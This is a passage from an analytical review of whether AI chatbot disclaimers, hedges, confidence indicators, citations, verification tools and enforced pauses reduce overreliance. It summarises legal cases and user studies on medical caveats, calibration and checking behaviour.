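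This is an argument about incentives, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies behave this way. Measuring this would require comparing how hard similar companies work on accuracy with and without a disclaimer's protection, but nearly all of them have one. The *Walters* ruling gives the argument only partial support. The court credited both OpenAI's warnings and its work on reducing errors, so a company that relied on a notice alone could not be sure of the same result. According to Eric Goldman's blog, however, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

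### The vanishing medical caveat

Sharma, Daneshjou and colleagues found in 2025 that disclaimers had almost vanished from AI models' answers about health. Their study in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, as Morton describes in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. Errors in health answers can kill, so if companies used disclaimers mainly to avoid liability, they would presumably want plenty of them there.

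The researchers gave the models 500 questions that patients had asked online and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They submitted each question and image three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it said that the model was not a licensed medical professional and that its response was no substitute for professional advice. For text questions, the average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

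The 18 models were spread over several years, so each yearly average depends on only a few of them and the exact starting figures don't mean much. The definition is also strict, and an answer that urged the patient to see a doctor at once would not count. The newer *Curbside Chatbots* audit found that a larger share of answers included a statement that the model was unqualified, and that most included advice to consult a professional. The two audits used different questions and models, so the higher figure doesn't show that caveats have returned. But the newer results suggest that advice to see a doctor may continue after models stop stating that they aren't doctors.

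O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher who defended disclaimers to the Guardian. He suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users, saying, "It's increasing the usage." He also thinks that leaving users to judge the answers suits the companies, because "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice."

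These two motives conflict, since a company that wanted to avoid blame would keep the caveats. Dropping them can serve both motives only because the other notices remain. The company still tells users to check answers in the line under the chat box and in the terms of use, which hardly interrupt anyone. Of the three notices, a caveat at the start of an answer about a breast lump is the most likely to catch a frightened reader's attention and to make the product seem less useful. A company that wanted as much legal protection as possible with the least loss of appeal would probably keep the line and the terms but drop the caveat.

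But the same pattern could have innocent causes. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers without a stock sentence about not being a doctor, so caveats could fade without anyone deciding to remove them. Developers might also think the sentence is redundant given a permanent notice, or that better models need it less. Sharma and colleagues respond to this last point that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice. Counting caveats can't show which explanation is right, but internal documents might, and lawsuits sometimes make those public.

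The decline in disclaimers on medical answers is evidence against the simplest cynical explanation, that companies put warnings on everything because their lawyers insist. It also makes it harder to defend the remaining notices as an effort to inform users. A company mainly worried that patients might trust its chatbot too much would have been slow to drop the one caveat that appeared beside the medical advice itself.

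Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the question and the chance of misunderstanding. The research on habituation supports adapting the disclaimer more than it supports including one in every answer. A sentence that appears in answers about both hiccups and chest pain will probably soon be as easy to ignore as the disclaimer under the chat box.

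### When users should do the checking

Shifting some responsibility to users can be fair. People have a right to know that a product makes mistakes, even if most of them already know and few will act on it. Removing a disclaimer because it changes little behaviour would leave new users less informed, and the company would seem to have been hiding the problem the first time something went wrong.

Users also know what depends on an answer, and therefore how much checking it deserves, but the company doesn't. When its chatbot explains how to convert ounces to grams, the company can't tell whether the user is baking a cake or measuring out medicine for a baby.

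A further argument applies to information that someone intends to publish. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends a system in which someone a chatbot defames would struggle to sue its maker but could more easily sue a newspaper that printed the falsehood. The newspaper chooses to publish, reaches far more readers than a single chat does, and employs people whose job is to check. Riehl's 90-minute check shows that this can work.

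A common principle in the economics of law is that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort or expense. By that standard, it made sense for Riehl to check the story about Walters. In the other case, it made sense for Air Canada to do the checking, because it knew its own policy and could correct the chatbot once for everybody. If a thousand customers each spent five minutes comparing the chatbot with the website, they would spend about 83 hours in total and still not know which to believe.

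Informing people of a risk is also different from making them bear it. A surgeon needs to tell patients before they agree to an operation that it can go wrong, but this warning doesn't excuse operating on the wrong knee. Similarly, the right to know is a good reason to display "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but it doesn't justify a clause that makes all use of the product the user's "sole risk".

The case for leaving errors to users is weakest when the error concerns someone else. The Munich publisher had no way of checking an AI Overview before other people read it. After finding the false claims, it wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form, which the publisher filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information,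 although it already knew which answer was in dispute. As the court pointed out, Google could have compared that answer with the pages it linked to without contacting anyone.

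## Does stating doubt about a particular answer work better?

A chatbot that wrote "I'm not sure, but" before only some of its answers could show users where to look for mistakes, which a general warning can't do.

Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are wrong. If all of them carry the same disclaimer, each answer still has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the system instead hedges on 30 answers, and 15 of those are wrong, a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with about 7% (five in 70) for an unhedged one. Someone with time to check 30 answers would find about six errors by choosing at random, but 15 by choosing the hedged ones.

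The benefit of hedging also depends on how users handle the hedged answers. If they follow all 100 answers, they get 80 right. If they follow the 70 unhedged answers and replace the other 30 with their own guesses, which are right half the time, they still get 80 right (65 + 15), so the hedges haven't helped. If they instead look up the 30 hedged answers in a source that is right 95% of the time, they get about 94 right.

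### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group worked without the AI, so its agreement with the AI's answers was a coincidence.

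| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Only the first-person hedges raised accuracy significantly compared with plain answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 14 points and the first-person hedge by only six. So it is unclear which wording prevents more mistakes.

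The first-person hedge more clearly made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to prefer the impersonal one. Of the people who saw the impersonal hedge, 7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 21% of those who saw the first-person hedge.

Much of the overreliance remained even when the AI stated doubt. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people without the AI were right about 65% of the time, while people who saw AI answers without a hedge were right 33% of the time. When the wrong answers began with a hedge, people were right 52% of the time with the first-person wording and 48% with the impersonal one.

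When the AI was right, however, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92% to 89%, and an impersonal one lowered it from 95% to 83%. These breakdowns are exploratory. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The experiment therefore shows how people react to hedges, but not how much an informative hedge would help them.

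Caution also did little harm in this experiment because half the answers were wrong. If a chatbot were right 80% of the time and put first-person hedges on 100 answers at random, the hedges would prevent about 1.7 mistakes and cause about 2.4, at the rates Kim and colleagues found.

Most encouragingly, hedges seem to have made people check answers. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hardly any of the experiments on general warnings recorded whether people checked. But a few participants were as cynical about the hedges as some people are about disclaimers. One suggested that the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility".

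### What the model's text leaves out

A hedge is useful only if it reflects the real chance of error. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about that chance readers don't receive. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gave to the option it chose, which users don't normally see.

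In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from three models, with the models' usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' estimates were higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time. So the models contained information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey. Readers also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right.

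In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", either alone or with a short or long explanation. People were more confident in answers with more certain wording, but also in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at the start. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because developers train models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

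The researchers then simulated a chatbot that hedges appropriately by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even though they had a better idea of which AI answers to doubt. Across these experiments, when people rejected the AI's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's choice was right 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

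### Labels and percentages

A product can also display doubt about an answer outside the text, as a label or a percentage. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. They found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 42% thought so even for role-playing and games. But asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common ways users checked an answer.

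One difficulty is that people disagree about what "confidence" means. Researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

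Eight interviews can't show how common each interpretation is. But if even a small share of users think "85% confident" means "already verified", an indicator meant to prompt checking will stop some of them from checking.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each saw a screenshot of one question with a right or wrong answer, about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or sources together with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

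People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence signal, so on average they leaned towards thinking even the low-confidence answers were accurate. No type of indicator significantly changed perceived accuracy compared with showing no indicator. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages produced slightly lower trust than plain labels.

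The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. Trust no longer differed between the types of indicator, but the gap in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. This doesn't count much against indicators, because an indicator is a substitute for knowing whether an answer is right and adds little once someone learns that the chatbot got a dose wrong. But the result suggests that a company can't expect a label to protect its reputation after an error.

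The small effect before the reveal is more discouraging. But people saw only one screenshot, had no decision to make and couldn't learn whether the labels were reliable. Someone who has seen several low-confidence answers turn out to be wrong might take the next label more seriously.

Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a confidence score means or how the system calculated it, though there is some evidence that such explanations have little effect. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty affected neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

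### Highlighting the doubtful words

A hedge or label on a whole answer doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. A chatbot might give a car's length and price correctly but get its cargo space wrong. Some designs therefore highlight individual words or numbers.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this on people choosing a vehicle for a delivery business. Participants had to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment without highlighting, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI users took about 1.6 minutes per choice, against 3.4 for the search engine users, and did equally well on routine pairs.

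For the last pair, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the AI often got wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people using the AI picked the right vehicle, compared with 93% of people using the ordinary search engine. The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large SUV, but nobody who saw it asked the AI about it again.

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI search tool. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting only and 58% with both colours.

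Most of the improvement came from people asking again. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison at once, two of the 19 who saw plain text followed up on the wrong answer, compared with 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting. People who saw highlighting followed up less often on an earlier answer that was correct (five of 24), so the colours directed much of the checking to where it was useful.

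The test conditions were close to a best case for highlighting. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so the red marks tended to fall on errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get correct figures. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

Highlighting did less well in Bo, Wan and Anderson's trial, the most direct comparison with a fixed disclaimer. This result does not support the idea that a more specific signal always works better.

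One reason may be that the probability a model gives a word is only a rough guide to whether a statement is true. Kim and colleagues point out that this probability may not reflect the kind of uncertainty users have in mind. A model that could equally well write "car" or "vehicle" may give each word a probability below 50% even though no fact is in doubt. It may also give a very high probability to a popular myth. Highlighting may work better when it marks what the user is likely to have to change. Warren and colleagues cite work in which programmers finished faster when the tool highlighted the code they were most likely to edit.

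### Can a system identify its own doubtful answers?

These signals can do little good unless the system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. One test is whether it declines to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, notes that tests with no penalty for wrong answers give models, and the labs that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. Its test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers.

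The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* defines as the proportion of wrong answers among all attempts that weren't correct, including refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, so when it didn't give a correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of refusing.

The rate varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

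Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 hard questions correctly. With a rate of 50%, it answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. With a rate of 4%, it gives only one or two wrong answers, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong.

A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In one set of standings from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Declining also differs from hedging, because a user who gets no answer can't be misled but misses a guess that might have been right or given them something to look up.

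For the answers a model does give, researchers can ask it to state a percentage and compare that with the results. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

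Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors are penalized heavily. Choosing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

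The best results show that stated confidence can be informative. Some questions asked for facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models typically stated 25% confidence in their answers to these, which fits a guess. But the questions were few and all multiple-choice, and the researchers designed them to expose certain kinds of ignorance. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested.

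Results from longer tasks are less reassuring. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading companies' models on reading charts and on finding answers in folders of financial documents. In the chart test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. On the hardest document questions, with irrelevant files mixed in, the models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

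These findings may differ because the tasks do. A model may have a usable signal that it has never seen a kiosk, but if it accurately copies a figure from an outdated document, it may have no signal that the answer is doubtful.

Part of the problem seems to be that models are poor at putting their internal signals into words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) that stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer, even though a simple statistical tool could extract a far more realistic estimate from its internal activity. The paper also cites work by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer would be right.

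The researchers then trained the model Qwen3-14B to state its internal estimate. On the kind of question used in training, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from about 18 percentage points to 2. On other kinds, it fell from 54 points to 11. This suggests that developers can train a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy much more closely, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of question.

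Even a gap of zero between stated confidence and accuracy would not guarantee that the confidence is useful, since a model that is right 80% of the time could achieve it by stating 80% confidence in every answer. Stated confidence helps users only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### When a wrong answer carries no hedge

In the example of 100 answers, five of the 20 wrong ones had no hedge. Users may take the missing hedge as a sign that those five answers are reliable, much as readers may trust headlines that lack a fact-check label.

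Whether hedges do more harm than good depends on how much checking they replace. Suppose a woman gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 20 of them wrong. She used to check half of them at random, which caught about ten errors. Now the chatbot hedges 30 answers, and she checks only those. If they contain 15 of the errors, she catches more than before with less work. But if the hedges fall at random, the 30 answers contain only about six errors, so she catches fewer than before even though the hedges give her a reason to feel safer.

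Kim and colleagues' results show no clear sign that hedging some answers makes people less careful with the rest. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers were right 33% of the time, the same as people who never saw hedges. People who saw first-person hedges were right 44% of the time, so the hedges on other answers may have made them more careful in general. But each person saw only eight answers, half of the AI answers had hedges, and the hedges gave no information about whether an answer was right. People who have seen mostly reliable hedges for months could well learn not to check the answers without them.

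Errors without a hedge may also be the hardest to catch. In these cases the system detected no sign of error, as with an outdated tax rule that thousands of web pages still repeat. Users who check the answer may then find the same mistake on those pages.

Stating high confidence is probably riskier than saying nothing. Kim and colleagues warn against confident first-person statements because earlier work found that they can increase overreliance. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust also fell more after the reveal when people had seen a high-confidence signal, though this may be partly because they had trusted the answer more at first.

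Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators should be conservative. Hedging more often reduces false reassurance but makes each hedge less informative. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 80, including all the wrong ones. Every unhedged answer is then right, but a hedged answer is wrong only 25% of the time, only slightly more than the 20% for all answers. Users might also soon stop noticing a hedge they see so often.

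A company could instead state doubt about only a few answers and keep a general warning for the rest. The warning would need wording such as "Answers without a warning can also be wrong", because "can make mistakes" doesn't correct the belief that the system has already marked its mistakes. None of these experiments tested that combination.

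## Do sources, checking tools and enforced pauses work better?

Even people who know that an answer might be wrong can have a good reason not to check it, because checking takes time and most answers are right. Checking is worth the effort when

chance of error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and takes five minutes to check. Checking is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes of the user's time, or cause equivalent expense or worry. An error about a film's running time is unlikely to do that, but an error about a visa rule quite possibly would. If the check takes one minute, the threshold falls to 20 minutes.

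A general warning doesn't change how likely an answer is to be wrong, how long it takes to check or how much time an error would waste. It can only correct users' idea of the chance of error or remind them of it. A good hedge does more because it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If half of the hedged answers are wrong, a five-minute check is worth making whenever an error would waste more than ten minutes. Sources and checking tools make the check faster. An enforced pause makes everyone spend a little time on every answer, including answers that aren't worth it.

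As models improve, it makes sense to check less. With a 1% chance of error, a five-minute check saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 500 minutes, or over eight hours.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of errors, the loss has to be twice as large to justify checking, so a five-minute check at a 5% chance of error is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed 200 minutes. The traveller who trusted an old forum post was worse off for having checked. Users are also likely to count only their own losses. Someone who repeats a chatbot's false story about a neighbour may lose nothing, so they have little reason to spend five minutes checking it.

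### Sources and explanations

Some of the researchers who tested hedges on medical questions later tested explanations and sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

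| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen facts that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers and seemed to raise agreement with right ones, and the difference between those two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

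The best design depends on how often the AI is right, because an explanation that makes people more trusting is useful when the AI is usually right. In the experiment, people did best with sources alone, answering about 53% of questions correctly. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people relied on it at the same rates as in the experiment, they would answer 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation.

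Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. The pages were real and relevant, but people who opened them still usually got the question wrong, so checking sources helps much less than the simple rule suggests.

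People also took longer when they opened a source, about 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1 when they didn't. Half the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, and people answered 60% of questions correctly when they opened a source and 49% when they didn't. That is roughly one more correct answer for every nine or ten extra minutes. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways, so the links may account for less of the improvement.

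People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and those questions may have been easier in other ways. Many false answers also contain no contradictions to notice.

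### Citations that support nothing

All the sources in that experiment were real and relevant, but chatbots sometimes give links that don't work or don't support the claim. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults saw answers on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. References made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the references were valid or were broken, invalid or invented.

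In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked their own questions of a system built on ChatGPT. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, although valid ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

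People could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over its number, which takes about a second, but they did this for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When people did look at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations. Even such a quick check can therefore remove the false reassurance that random citations give.

Both experiments measured trust, so they don't show that anyone acted on a false answer because of a bad citation. But they suggest that a source can make checking easier while also making people feel less need to check. A company can't count on the easier checking unless its sources support its answers and people open them.

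In ordinary conversations, chatbots often refer to evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed chatbot conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. Among 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and drew a response from the user, 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. These figures overstate the gap, because about a third of the apparent references to authority were false positives and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen. Still, a phrase such as "according to official guidance" can reassure readers without giving them a source to open.

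### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation may do less harm if it also gives reasons to doubt the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed each participant eight AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, four of them correct, and asked whether each answer was right. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

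When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones.

A summary of the model's reasoning also did slightly better than the bare answer on both figures, at 66% and 51%, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only version that improved both. Each version had only 25 participants, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so the seven-point drop with two-sided explanations could easily be chance. Two-sided explanations are still attractive because they give readers something to weigh without sending them to another website. They would fail if the model's arguments against its right answers were as persuasive as those against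 its wrong ones.

### Do people check when they can?

Many experiments on reliance forbid outside searches, but in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any website while answering six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer appeared with each question and was wrong half the time. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

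Participants tended to check every answer or none, with 82 visiting websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether someone checked hardly depended on the question or on whether the chatbot was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. People were more likely to visit non-AI websites if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were poor judges of this. The same belief also led them to reject many right answers.

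If people weighed the effort of checking against the risk, they would check the answers most likely to be wrong or most harmful if wrong. These participants seem to have followed a personal habit instead. But the stakes were the same for every question, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked a drug dose more carefully than a fact about forests. They also knew the extension was recording their visits, which may have made them check more than usual.

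Checking did not reliably help. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results conflict. People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but mainly when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, they were not clearly more accurate. A second AI may therefore be better at confirming right answers than at catching errors, and it may make the same mistakes as the first.

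A tool built into the chatbot could make checking easier. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, for example that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to press it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button.

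The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. This is one of the few direct comparisons between something like a disclaimer and a way to check, and the results favour providing a way to check.

The assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether the button also made people doubt right answers. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, though this concern doesn't apply to those who had to click. Each person also submitted only one question, and curiosity about a new button could fade with repeated use. A larger problem is that a real tool would have to determine whether the evidence supports an answer. Like the debunking in Spearing and colleagues' experiments, it helps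 only if someone or something has found the error.

Biswas and Lin analysed conversations that people had with chatbots when no researcher was watching. Users questioned the chatbot in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers, either by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing the answer. This questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users questioned the chatbot in more than 70% of those replies. These conversations were more often about technical help than about writing, perhaps because people can discover that code is faulty by running it.

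Users questioned answers more often when the answer contained a disclaimer, which here means a stated condition or limit. Compared with carrying on, asking for support was about 1.5 times as likely after such an answer, and disputing it was about 1.7 times as likely. For answers that suggested checking the information, both ratios were smaller, at about 1.2. These are some of the few figures on disclaimers from everyday use, but they don't show that the disclaimers caused the questions. Chatbots probably add more caveats on difficult or disputed subjects, where users would have asked more questions anyway.

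The 28.7% figure is also a poor measure of verification. The records don't include clicks or searches elsewhere, so they miss someone who looked up a dose without saying so. But they count someone who only asked "Are you sure?", which sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake.

### Enforced pauses

A product can also make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call devices that do this cognitive forcing functions. Checklists in medicine and aviation are examples. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI advice. In the first, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked for it.

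The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The comparison groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of its confidence.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people with a pause followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people without one. People with a pause found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those without. People working without any AI found it 49% of the time in the same meals, so the pauses removed only part of the harm from bad advice. The three versions of the pause didn't differ significantly from one another.

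Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a pause and 56% without one. They did better with a pause when the AI was wrong, but the paper's averages imply that when it was right, their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Over 100 meals, a pause would correct about five mistakes and cause about four new ones. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same rates would give about one correction and five new mistakes.

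These are rough estimates from rounded figures. But they suggest that pauses have the same problem as general suspicion.

Users disliked the pauses less than their reputation suggests. They rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5 with a pause and 2.64 without one. They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences were not significant. Across all participants, those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier work in which people often found the most effective pauses frustrating or cumbersome. People might also feel differently about a 30-second wait in a short paid task than about the same wait 40 times a day at work.

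Later results are less consistent. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work by Ashktorab and colleagues on pauses meant to protect people from hallucinations. During these pauses, people were asked to read the material first, highlight parts of it or write their own answer. According to the paper, this work suggests that pauses can sometimes worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion uncritically. One possible reason is that people feel entitled to trust a result after visibly following a careful procedure.

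Many of the experiments on disclaimers already included a pause of this kind, because participants answered alone first. That may have removed some overreliance, leaving less for the disclaimer to reduce, so disclaimers might help ordinary chatbot users more than these experiments suggest.

### Saying where a system fails

A warning can describe the kinds of task that a system does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings on 225 people, who either spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. One group worked alone, another used a simulated AI, and a third used the AI and also saw a note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever an item belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong.

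Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but only 40% of the items in one weak category and 20% in another. The researchers had told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, so people without the notes had good reason to trust it too much.

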